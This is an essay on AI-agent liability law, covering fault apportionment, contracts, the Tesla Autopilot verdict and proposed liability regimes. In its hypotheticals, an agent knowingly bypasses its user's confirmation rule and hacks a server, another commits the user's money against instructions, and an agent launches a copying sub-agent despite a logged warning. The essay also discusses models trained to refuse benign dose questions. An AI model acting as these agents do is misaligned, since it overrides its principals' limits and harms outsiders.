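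Under *several liability*, each party owes only its own share. The wholesaler has to pursue all three, and if the developer is insolvent, she loses $50,000.

Under *joint and several liability*, she can collect the full $100,000 from any one of them. If she chooses the deployer, it can claim $20,000 from the restaurant and $50,000 from the developer. If all three can pay, each ends up paying the same amount as under several liability. But if the developer is insolvent, the deployer recovers only the restaurant's $20,000 and bears the remaining $80,000.

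Some states avoid this by reallocating the missing share. They split the developer's $50,000 between the restaurant and the deployer in the ratio of those two parties' shares, 20 to 30, so the restaurant owes $20,000 more and the deployer $30,000 more.

| Rule | User bears | Deployer bears | Developer bears | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several, everyone solvent | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
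| Several, developer insolvent | $20,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several, everyone solvent | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, developer insolvent, victim collects from deployer | $20,000 | $80,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Joint and several with reallocation, developer insolvent | $40,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |

States disagree so much about this step that the American Law Institute set out five alternative schemes instead of recommending one. For agents, the case against pure several liability is quite strong. Many agents come from small start-ups that may not exist by the time of a trial, and the wholesaler had no say in which agent the restaurant used, whereas the deployer could have checked its supplier's finances. Joint and several liability is harder to justify when a user with a 2% share is the only solvent party, and some states apply it only to defendants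 whose share of responsibility is above a certain percentage.

Reallocation can also include a victim who was partly to blame. In a preliminary paper, the New Zealand Law Commission recommended letting courts divide an uncollectible share among all the parties, including the claimant. If the wholesaler, rather than the restaurant, had been 20% responsible, a court could make the deployer pay $60,000 and leave her with a loss of $40,000.

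Intentional wrongs often follow different rules. Suppose the user behind the forged invoice disappears with the money. A jury assigns 90% of the responsibility to him and 10% to the deployer, which had ignored reports of this exact fraud. Under the Restatement, the deployer would also be liable for the user's share, because it had a duty to protect people from that specific risk. So proving that the user conceived the fraud might reduce the deployer's percentage without reducing what it has to pay.

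### A hospital and its supplier

The UK taskforce illustrates the English rules with a National Health Service trust that uses a faulty AI diagnostic tool and is the only party dealing directly with the patient. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep the patient safe, and it would then have to seek a contribution from the developer under the 1978 Act.

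Suppose the patient's loss is £1 million. If the trust did nothing wrong and the developer was careless, a judge could order the developer to reimburse the trust in full, since the Act allows a contribution to be a "complete indemnity". If a radiologist had also overlooked an obvious tumour, the judge would probably make the trust bear part of the loss.

The trust can claim a contribution only from someone who is also liable for the same damage. Mandagere reports that the developer of such a tool may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm. If the developer could not have foreseen the problem, and no other rule makes it liable, the trust bears the whole £1 million, although neither the trust nor the developer was careless.

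The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors, has warned that they could become a "liability sink" for AI's mistakes, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*. It wants the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the UK's product liability law, to treat AI tools as products. The taskforce thinks strict liability probably applies only to AI built into physical products, Slaughter and May report. Extending strict liability to other AI tools would help hospitals as well as patients, because hospitals would have someone to claim a contribution from.

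The Act also makes it easier for the trust to settle. If it pays the patient in good faith, it can claim a contribution without proving that it was liable. It only has to show that it would have been liable if the patient's version of the facts were true.

### What a contract can change

An *indemnity* moves an entire loss from one party to another. Contracts for AI services often include one that protects the supplier. For example, OpenAI's 2025 terms of use for ChatGPT's individual plans outside Europe required businesses using those plans to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims arising from their use.

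If the restaurant had given the developer an indemnity like this, the restaurant's bill would rise from $20,000 to $70,000. The deployer would still owe $30,000, and the developer would owe nothing in the end. If the clause had also covered the deployer, the restaurant would bear the full $100,000, despite having the smallest share of the fault.

The wholesaler never agreed to these terms, so she can still sue the developer. An indemnity only gives the developer a claim against the restaurant, which is worth little if the restaurant is bankrupt. Many courts also require clear wording before they apply an indemnity to the protected company's own carelessness. That seems wise here, because the restaurant couldn't have added the missing check, and a developer that can pass on the damages has less reason to add it.

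A cap on liability instead limits what a customer can claim for his own loss. The same OpenAI terms capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the fees for the previous twelve months. If Shortwave had a similar cap and Heyneman paid $50 a month, he could recover at most $600 of his roughly $4,600 loss, even if a jury put all the blame on Shortwave.

Under the 1978 Act, a cap agreed between the victim and a supplier before the damage occurred also limits what other defendants can claim from that supplier. If a customer had agreed to a £600 cap with the developer but recovered £100,000 from the deployer, the deployer could claim no more than £600 from the developer. The Act also leaves contractual indemnities between defendants in place. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, therefore consider the contracts in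 an AI supply chain the most important source of liability rules in most commercial settings.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A fatal crash in Florida shows how much a jury's percentages of fault can differ from what people pay. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the SUV.

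In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share was divided into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo.

McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, so he will not pay his 67%, as The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) explains. Florida generally uses several liability, so Tesla did not have to cover his share. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed the whole $129 million, less some credit for the settlement.

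The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. These punish one defendant's conduct, so the percentages don't apply to them. The 67–33 split therefore affected less than a fifth of the roughly $243 million Tesla was ordered to pay.

At trial, Tesla argued that no driver-assistance system of this kind could have prevented the crash. The victims' lawyers criticised the name "Autopilot", Tesla's failure to restrict the system to suitable roads, and its weak checks on whether drivers were paying attention, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury seems to have accepted part of each argument.

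Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July several business groups supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They point out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and say that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They argue that Tesla should not have been liable at all, not that its 33% share was too high.

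The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment overturned. Failing that, they want the punitive damages cut to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August.

The case resembles those involving AI agents because the jury had to divide responsibility between a user who relied too heavily on an automated system and a company that made this easy. Autopilot was not an agent in the full sense, though, since the driver was supposed to supervise it throughout. The jury's two percentages add up to 100, so it gave no share to Autopilot itself.

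The result would have been very different if McGee had been the one suing. According to Marquette's account, most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver, and a driver with 67% of the fault would recover nothing in most states. Heyneman is in the driver's position, because he was both the user and the person who lost money.

Later verdicts offer little guidance on agents. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for designing social media platforms that were addictive to minors. It made Meta responsible for 70% of $3 million in compensation and Google for 30%, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The jurors set punitive damages separately, at $2.1 million for Meta and $900,000 for Google, which is the same ratio. The jury was dividing fault between two companies, not between a company and its user.

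Chatbot cases could produce a closer comparison, but Character.AI and Google settled two of them on undisclosed terms without admitting liability (The Nation, 2026). Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes a coordinated proceeding under way in California for a group of lawsuits over ChatGPT. No jury appears to have divided fault between an agent's developer and its user yet.

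### The agent's share

A jury that did so might want to blame the agent. Suppose it attributes 40% of the cause of a $100,000 loss to the agent's own choice, 35% to the developer and 25% to the user. The agent can't pay its $40,000, and a court could deal with this in four ways:

| Who takes the agent's 40% | Developer pays | User pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and user, in the ratio 35 to 25 | $58,300 | $41,700 | $0 |
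| Developer | $75,000 | $25,000 | $0 |
| User | $35,000 | $65,000 | $0 |
| Nobody | $35,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 |

The proportional split follows from the ordinary rules on comparative fault. The Restatement assigns percentages only to a "person whose legal responsibility has been established", which excludes software. Those percentages must add up to 100, so a court that removed the agent and kept the ratio between the other two would get 58.3% and 41.7%.

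Product liability supports holding the developer responsible. If an agent is defective because it lacks a check, its harmful choice is how the defect causes damage, much as a crash is how bad brakes cause damage. The developer would then be liable for that choice as well as for its own carelessness. This holds only if the agent was defective, so the developer would not be liable on this basis for a bad choice by a reasonably designed agent.

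The user would pay the agent's share of the damages if the law treated the agent as the user's employee, but it does not. The closest existing rule makes a hospital liable to its patients for harm caused by a faulty tool. An indemnity clause can also make the user pay the agent's share.

Leaving the 40% with the victim would require several liability and a jury that could assign fault to a machine. California's AB 316 makes this harder by barring defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defence. Leaving the victim with that share would also be the worst of the four results, since a company could pay less in damages by making its agents more independent.

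Dividing damages is harder when agents from several companies work together. Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, suggests that legislators choose between joint and several liability, proportional fault, and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The presumption is practical because a victim may be able to identify the agent that took the original request but not the ones it passed the work to.

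It would be better if juries never assigned the 40%. The Restatement's comments warn against dividing a single injury by causation, because joint causes don't each produce a separate part of it. An agent's choice also depends on the people around it. The agent cancelled the booking because of how the developer trained it, what the deployer let it do and what the restaurant asked for. A jury should therefore treat the choice as evidence of how careless each of them was, and divide 100% of the damages among the three.

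If a jury has already blamed the agent, the proportional split is the safest remedy because it doesn't depend on the agent's share of the blame, which nobody knows how to measure reliably. Suppose the jury had given the agent 70%, the developer 17.5% and the user 12.5%. Under the proportional split, the developer would still pay 58.3% of the damages and the user 41.7%, whereas giving the agent's share to the user would leave him paying 82.5%.

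In the Davos case, whether Heyneman recovers anything depends on the same choice. If a jury applied these percentages to his loss of nearly €4,000, he would recover about €2,330 from Shortwave under the proportional split, or €3,000 if the developer took the agent's share. If Heyneman took the agent's share himself, he would recover €1,400 in California, where a victim with most of the blame can still recover something, and nothing in most other states. Each figure assumes that the rules on purely financial loss and any cap in his contract would not block or reduce his claim.

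### Equal shares in a patent

Patent law divides rewards much more crudely. Everyone who contributed enough to be a joint inventor owns an equal undivided interest in the whole patent, unless they agree otherwise, and anyone who contributed less gets nothing.

*Ethicon v. U.S. Surgical* (Federal Circuit, 1998) shows how unequal joint inventors' contributions can be. InBae Yoon, a doctor, had patented a surgical device for making openings in the abdomen. He and his licensee, Ethicon, sued U.S. Surgical for infringement. U.S. Surgical then found Young Jae Choi, an electronics technician who had worked with Yoon but was not named on the patent, and obtained a licence from him. The court found that Choi had contributed to only two of the patent's 55 claims, but that this made him a co-owner of all 55. Co-owners normally have to sue together, and Choi would not join, so the case ended.

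If tort law worked this way, the restaurant, the deployer and the developer would each owe a third of the wholesaler's $100,000. American tort law used to be similar. Under a model law from 1955, courts were to ignore relative degrees of fault when dividing a loss among wrongdoers, so two careless drivers would normally pay half each. States largely gave up this approach as they adopted comparative fault.

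Equal shares cause fewer problems in patent law because co-owners aren't dividing a fixed sum. Each can make and sell the invention without paying the others, and one person's use does not stop another's. With damages, every dollar that one defendant avoids paying must be borne by another defendant or the victim. Inventors who work together can also agree on different shares beforehand, but the restaurant is unlikely to do so with a developer it has never dealt with.

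Setting a minimum share of fault for full liability is more attractive than dividing the damages equally. Under joint and several liability, a user with 2% of the fault might have to pay everyone's share, and a minimum would prevent this. But excusing that user completely would go too far, because 2% of a very large loss can still be a lot of money.

### Computing the shares

Game theory provides a way to calculate each party's share of the damages from its causal role, instead of asking a jury to estimate it. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing a group's joint result among its members. For every order in which the members could have joined, one member's arrival completes the result. Each member's share is the fraction of orders in which they are that member.

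Suppose the wholesaler's loss required the developer's missing check and an agent that could act without asking. Either the deployer or the restaurant could switch off the confirmation step, and both did so. The loss therefore needs the developer plus at least one of the other two. There are six possible orders:

| Order of joining | Who completes the harm |
|---|---|
| Developer, user, deployer | User |
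| Developer, deployer, user | Deployer |
| User, developer, deployer | Developer |
| Deployer, developer, user | Developer |
| User, deployer, developer | Developer |
| Deployer, user, developer | Developer |

The developer completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3, or about $66,700. The user and the deployer each complete it in one order, so their shares are 1/6 each, or about $16,700.

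This improves on the usual test of causation, which asks whether the harm would have happened but for a party's conduct. The restaurant can truthfully say that the harm would have happened anyway because the deployer had already switched off the confirmation step, and the deployer can likewise point to the restaurant's conduct. A court that applied the test strictly would then release both and leave the developer to pay all the damages.

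Mishcon de Reya explain that the English law principle of *material contribution to damage* can apply when several parties breached a duty and contributed to one harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the taskforce's example, in which two waste plants, one run by people and the other using an AI system, carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution past a threshold. If both discharges were needed, both plants would already meet the usual test for causation. The principle matters more if there are three plants and any two would have been enough to pass the threshold. Shapley's method would then assign each plant a third of the damages.

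However, parties that contribute equally to a harm may not be equally at fault. Suppose one plant dumped its waste deliberately to save money, while the other had a small, brief failure in a well-run system. Even if their waste did the same damage, the first plant would bear far more of the responsibility under the Restatement's first factor. Likewise, the wholesaler's loss might have depended on a flaw that no developer could have found. Shapley's method would still assign the developer two-thirds, but a court applying negligence law would find the developer not liable and assign it no share.

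A court could partly fix this by counting only careless acts. It would compare what each party did with what a reasonable party would have done, so a careful developer would add nothing to the harm and get a share of zero. The calculation would still treat a slip and a deliberate act alike.

The method also requires a court to know what would have happened under every combination of the parties' conduct. Three parties make eight combinations, and ten make 1,024. Rerunning the agent could provide estimates for only some of them.

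The shares also depend on how many companies do the work. Suppose one company trained the model, another built the agent around it, and the harm required mistakes by both. Each developer's share is then 5/12, and the user's and the deployer's are 1/12 each. The developers' combined share has risen from 2/3 to 5/6 only because two companies did the work of one. To avoid this, a court would have to decide which companies to count as one party before calculating the shares.

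## Rules proposed for harms that no person chose

Alice asks her AI assistant to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. She has told it to check with her before doing anything sensitive, and it can read her card details from a document she keeps with a cloud storage company. At midnight the storage service is down for maintenance. The agent writes in its reasoning that the next step is serious and that it would normally ask, but that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up. It then hacks into the company's servers. The attack causes further downtime and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers later lose money to identity thieves.

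This invented case comes from *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote after meetings with a group of lawyers and academics, some of them from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The group accepted that the hack could have happened even if everyone in the story had taken reasonable care. Under negligence law, the storage company and its customers would then have to bear their own losses.

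Such cases may be rarer than they seem, because in negligence law usually only the type of harm has to be foreseeable to the defendant. IMDA gives the example of a company that runs a trading agent. The company might not expect the agent to steal from other people's accounts, but it would expect that the agent could lose people money. Some members of the group went further and argued that everyone knows agents do unexpected things, so their unpredictability is foreseeable. But foreseeing a risk doesn't make a company liable if it took every reasonable precaution.

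The Davos incident is probably not a case of this kind, because an obvious check seems to have been missing. Suppose instead that Heyneman told the agent to spend nothing and left every confirmation setting on, and that Shortwave had built and thoroughly tested a check that stops payments. The agent then promised 24,000 francs in a text message so oddly worded that the check missed it. The organisers turned away another sponsor and lost 10,000 francs.

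A court might first ask whether the deal stands. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case from 2020 that IMDA recounts, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led one trading program to sell to another at about 250 times the market rate. Most of the judges asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, and they upheld the trades because he had not known of any mistake. One judge would have asked instead whether any reasonable trader could have thought the price was not an error. The majority's test suits an AI agent badly, because the agent's programmer never considered the particular deal. In Davos there was a person on the other side, so a court could ask what he knew. Cancelling the promise would still leave the organisers without their other sponsor, so this section assumes that the promise doesn't bind Heyneman and that the organisers want compensation.

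### What AB 316 leaves open

California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, took effect on 1 January 2026, a few weeks before the Davos incident. Heyneman and Shortwave are both in San Francisco, so the statute could well govern a dispute between them.

Under the rest of the statute, a defendant can still raise any other defence, offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and show that someone else was at fault. Shortwave could not argue that it is not responsible because Tasklet made the promise on its own, but it could use much the same facts to argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen such a message. AB 316 creates no new ground for liability. The organisers would still have to prove negligence or a defective product, and in the careful version of Davos they would lose.

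The statute does help when a careless defendant wants to blame the AI. A recent lawsuit may show how much room it leaves for other defences. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing very capable models without adequate safeguards. If AB 316 applies to a suit by the state, OpenAI can't argue in its defence that the models acted by themselves, but it can still argue that its safeguards were reasonable.

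### Bills in Congress and the states

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue over harmful AI systems on product liability principles. A victim could sue over a defective design, a missing warning, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous condition. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers developments up to mid-2026, still lists the Act as a proposal.

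The bill would help Heyneman in the real case in two ways. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, which American product liability normally leaves out, and it would stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability through their terms of service. The careful version would be harder because the organisers would have to show that a well-tested agent was still defective, and one strange message may not be enough.

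A bill introduced in Rhode Island's Senate in 2025, S 358, went further. It would have made developers of AI models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the AI, but it did not pass that year. Under such a rule, the organisers could recover damages without proving carelessness, if "injury" includes lost money. Heyneman could not use the rule because he was the user. Most of the other state measures that Ramakrishnan lists deal with companion chatbots and have little to do with an agent that negotiates. One example is a Florida bill that would let minors and their guardians sue for up to $10,000 per violation.

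Congress could override state rules like these. The AI LEAD Act would displace only state laws that conflict with it, and would let states give people stronger protection. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state's liability statute by itself. Congress would have to pass a law, or a court would have to strike the statute down.

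### What each rule does to care

Economists judge a liability rule partly by the precautions it leads people to take before an accident. Suppose an agent might cause an outsider a $10,000 loss. The developer can add a check that costs $100 per customer per year, and the user can supervise the agent, which takes $200 worth of time.

| Who takes care | Yearly chance of the accident | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total |
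|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| User only | 5% | $200 | $500 | $700 |
| Developer only | 4% | $100 | $400 | $500 |
| Both | 1% | $300 | $100 | $400 |

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. If only one party could take precautions, this rule would place liability on the developer, but the best result requires both the developer and the user to take them.

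If the developer is strictly liable for everything, it will add the check, because spending $100 saves it $600 in expected damages. But the user then pays no damages, so he has no financial reason to supervise, and the total cost is $500 instead of $400. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and some members of the IMDA group worried that strict liability would create it.

An ordinary negligence rule does better. A developer that skips the check while the user is careful faces $500 in expected damages, and a user who doesn't supervise while the developer is careful faces $400. So both take care, and the total is $400. But because neither was careless, neither pays if an accident happens anyway, and the outsider bears the remaining expected loss of $100.

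In *Liability for robots II* (2022), Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi proposed a rule they call *manufacturer residual liability*. A careless operator pays for the harm, and the manufacturer pays for accidents that happen even though people used the robot carefully. In the example, the user still supervises because he would otherwise be liable. The developer still adds the check, and now pays the outsider that last $100.

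Residual liability also gives the developer a reason to do more than a court would require. For example, research costing $40 per customer might halve the remaining risk, from 1% to 0.5%, and so reduce expected harm by $50. Under negligence, a developer that already meets the standard of care gains nothing from this research unless a court would consider it careless to skip it, and courts are not good at judging research that nobody has done yet. Under residual liability, the developer keeps the $50 saving, which more than covers the cost of the research.

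Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has long made a related argument about how much of a risky activity people engage in. Suppose an agent is worth $350 a year to a user, after its ordinary running costs. Under a negligence rule, the user bears $300 in costs of care, at least half of it in his own time, so he uses the agent. But the total cost is $400, because accidents that happen despite this care cost an outsider another $100. If the developer has to pay for those accidents, it adds $100 to the price, and the user does without the agent.

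This arithmetic assumes that the developer can pay. Suppose it can pay only $2,200 per claim before going bankrupt. Under residual liability, skipping the check costs it $110 in expected damages (5% of $2,200), while adding the check costs $100 plus $22 in expected damages for the accidents that still happen, so it skips the check. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing, so it compares $100 with $110 and adds the check. Ramakrishnan uses this effect, well known in the economics of liability, to argue for negligence when AI could cause enormous harm. But a developer that can pay only $1,000 per claim will skip the check under both rules.

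Residual liability seems the most promising of these rules for the hypothetical version of the Davos incident in which Heyneman was careful. In that version he supervised as well as anyone could while asleep, so Shortwave would pay the organisers. In the real incident, liability would depend on whether he was careless, which brings back the arguments about his prompt and settings. If the law made Shortwave pay first, the organisers could at least leave Shortwave and Heyneman to settle that question between themselves.

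### Dangers too large to pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed strict liability with a different aim in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* and earlier work. He worries about catastrophes so large that no company could pay for them and no insurer would cover them. He wants courts to treat the training and release of some advanced systems as an *abnormally dangerous activity*, a category that already makes people who blast with explosives liable for harm even if they were careful. He would also allow punitive damages after a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe.

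Punitive damages for smaller accidents would charge developers in advance for a disaster that nobody could pay for afterwards. Suppose a release carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 million, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a smaller accident of the same type. To make the developer's expected liability include that $10 million, a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages each time the smaller accident happened.

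Such an award would meet serious resistance. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. Someone would also have to estimate the one-in-a-million probability. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally refused to apply the abnormally dangerous category to companies that sell dangerous things, rather than to people who use them. The category also usually excludes activities in common use, according to Ramakrishnan, and powerful models are likely to become common.

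Weil rejects negligence mainly because courts applying it consider only which extra precaution the defendant should have taken. If nobody knows how to prevent a model's strange behaviour, no precaution was missing. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be careless. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This reply works well for a model that is likely to do something terrible, but it doesn't help much with Tasklet, which was probably reasonable to sell even though it sometimes goes wrong.

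Weil's rules would leave the Davos case to ordinary law, because it involves no catastrophe and a court would not consider an unwanted sponsorship abnormally dangerous.

### Judging the agent by a human standard

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should hold AI to objective standards because a program has no intentions for a court to discover. A court can ask whether the people who designed or used the program took reasonable care to reduce the risk, or it can treat the program as if it intended what a person doing the same thing would have intended. Liability then falls on the people and companies behind the program. Their guiding idea is that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human worker with a machine.

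This principle works quite well for the promise in Davos. A human assistant who committed her client to 24,000 francs against clear instructions would be at fault, so the organisers should not be worse off because the assistant was software. But the principle doesn't settle whether responsibility should fall on Heyneman, who replaced a human assistant with an agent, or on Shortwave, which sold him the agent.

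Comparing agents with humans also works less well as agents do more. Ramakrishnan raises this objection to proposals to hold developers liable whenever a model is "negligent". If nearly all doctors use the same diagnostic model, its error rate will match the profession's, so it can never fall below the profession's standard. There is also no obvious human to compare with a general assistant that runs a whole house and burns it down. The hack in Alice's case doesn't raise this problem, because breaking into a server is wrong for anyone.

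*Operational Agency*, which Mukherjee and Chang offer as the more conservative of their two approaches, also starts from the agent's behaviour but uses it only as evidence about people. Three features of the system stand in for the three things a court usually looks for:

- The goals that the designers built into it stand in for intent.
- Its ability to predict results stands in for foresight.
- Its safeguards stand in for the standard of care.

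The court then draws a graph with the people, companies and AI systems as points, joins them with arrows for instructions and design choices, and marks each arrow as heavy, moderate or light. In the paper's main example, a user innocently asks for a report on market trends, and the agent launches a second agent that copies protected material. The developer had rewarded fast data collection over legal compliance, and the system had logged a warning of probable infringement and carried on. The court marks the developer's arrow as heavy and the user's as light.

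In the real Davos incident, this would direct a court to useful documents, such as those showing whether Shortwave's tests rewarded finishing tasks more than obeying instructions. In the careful version, all the arrows are light, and no one pays. The test for foresight may also be too broad. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a developer who trains a model on material describing a risk should not be able to plead ignorance of that risk. Many models are trained on much of the internet, which includes material about almost every risk, so a court that took this literally would find almost everything foreseeable. Using internal warnings as evidence also gives developers a reason to build systems that record fewer of them.

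### Paying without tracing the cause

In their other approach, *functional equivalence*, Mukherjee and Chang don't try to separate the human's part from the machine's when reasonable records can't do it. Developers would be strictly liable in dangerous fields, and organisations that deploy agents would carry wider liability for what happens in their business. For small and common harms, a no-fault scheme would pay victims without a lawsuit. Users would remain liable in negligence for misuse they could have foreseen.

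The proposed scheme is modelled on the American vaccine injury programme, which is funded by a small tax on each dose. If a million people who use agents each paid a levy of $1 a month, the fund would collect $12 million a year, enough for about 2,600 losses the size of Heyneman's before administrative costs. It could pay quickly, without anyone having to establish who thought of the sponsorship. However, the levy would do nothing for prevention unless its rate depended on each company's record, because a flat rate charges careful and careless developers the same amount. Paying users as well as outsiders would also attract claims from people who simply regret what they asked for.

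Mukherjee and Chang propose reducing the liability of firms that can show good testing, monitoring and oversight. This rewards care, but the victim of a very careful company could receive less than the victim of a careless one, in cases where negligence law already fails to compensate victims. The no-fault fund would have to make up the difference.

Compulsory insurance could compensate victims when the party who owes them money can't pay. In Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The IMDA group discussed a similar arrangement in which the law would name one company to pay first, chosen for its finances or its closeness to the victim.

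Insurance also restores the incentive that bankruptcy removes. If the developer with $2,200 has to insure the full $10,000 under residual liability, a fair premium is $500 without the check and $100 with it, so the check saves four times what it costs. This depends on the insurer being able to tell whether the check is in place and works. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and last year's claims may be a poor guide to an agent built on a new model. A single flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims in the same week, whereas car crashes are mostly independent. Insurers seem wary. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

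Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for deployers would discourage the use of agents if companies could not manage the risk or insure against it. They want a register that ties every agent to a legal person, with machine-readable limits that software checks before the agent acts. A register would help victims find a defendant, which matters most for agents like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh. But it would not by itself determine whether a defendant who took care to avoid the harm should pay for it.

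### Giving the agent its own money

A more radical proposal is to have the agent pay from its own assets. The law could give it a limited legal status and require someone to supply it with funds, much as a company has its own bank account. *Operational Agency* cites a Roman precedent. Enslaved people had no legal personality, but a master could give an enslaved person a fund to manage, called a *peculium*. Someone who traded with the enslaved person could claim the whole debt from the master if the master had ordered the transaction. If the deal arose from managing the fund, the master was liable only up to the fund's value.

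That division resembles the conception rule. If Heyneman had ordered the sponsorship, he would owe everything. If the agent had found it by itself, the organisers could claim only what was in the agent's fund. A fund would also have shown them that a sponsor with 500 francs behind it could not pay 24,000.

The limit is also dangerous, because someone who can choose the size of the fund can put 500 francs in it and let the agent take risks worth a thousand times as much. Critics of legal personality for AI, including Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, warn that such a "person" would take on responsibilities that people ought to bear, and that nobody could punish it. The European Union's advisers rejected the European Parliament's idea of electronic persons for similar reasons. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood. Requiring a minimum fund large enough for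 likely claims would answer part of the objection, but compulsory insurance would do the same job without creating a new kind of person.

For the careful version of Davos, in which the organisers lost 10,000 francs, the rules produce very different results:

| Rule | What triggers payment | Who pays | Main ways out | Who bears the 10,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Fault or defect under existing law | The party at fault | Any defence except the AI's autonomy | Organisers |
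| AI LEAD Act | A defective or unreasonably dangerous system | Usually the developer | The system was not defective | Probably the organisers |
| Rhode Island bill | Certain injuries to a non-user | Developer | The victim was a user | Developer, if lost money counts |
| Residual liability | An accident despite careful use | Manufacturer | The user was careless | Shortwave |
| Weil's proposal | Harm from an abnormally dangerous system | Developer | The system was not that dangerous | Organisers |
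| Ayres and Balkin | Conduct below an objective standard | People who design or use the agent | The conduct met the standard | Shortwave or Heyneman, if the court judges the promise as a human's |
| *Operational Agency* | Evidence of fault in design or use | The people at fault | Careful design and use | Organisers |
| Functional equivalence | Harm with no traceable origin | Enterprise or fund | Good records; safe harbour for careful firms | A fund, if records don't settle the origin |
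| Insurance that pays first | Harm by an insured agent | Insurer | Policy limits and exclusions | Shortwave's insurer |
| Legal status with assets | A debt or wrong of the agent's | The agent's fund | The fund is empty | The fund, then the organisers |

### The case for keeping negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks most of these proposals undervalue what AI does for people other than its makers. A developer that pays for all the harm its model causes, but collects only part of the benefit, will be too cautious. Suppose a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to hurt himself, it will train the model to refuse worried parents as well. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

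Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change what the developer does about the medicine question. The developer would take the money and still have the model refuse, because each answer would still carry a risk and bring no reward. A subsidy for each useful answer would work, but no government could run it.

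This argument is persuasive about information but much less so about Alice's agent. Hacking a storage company has hardly any benefit to protect. If strict liability made developers train their agents to give up on a class rather than break into a server, little would be lost. The same is true of promising a user's money against his instructions. Strict liability limited to acts like these would avoid most of the harm that Ramakrishnan fears.

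The article comes fairly close to such a rule. Under its proposal, when a model does something plainly wrong, a jury could infer that the developer was careless without expert evidence about how the company trained or tested it. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it took care. Ramakrishnan also admits that negligence law leaves many agent cases uncovered, because it rarely protects people from purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants prepared a careless report on a client, and a lender who relied on it could not recover its money from them. By the same logic, an AI company whose sales agent defrauds a stranger may owe the stranger nothing.

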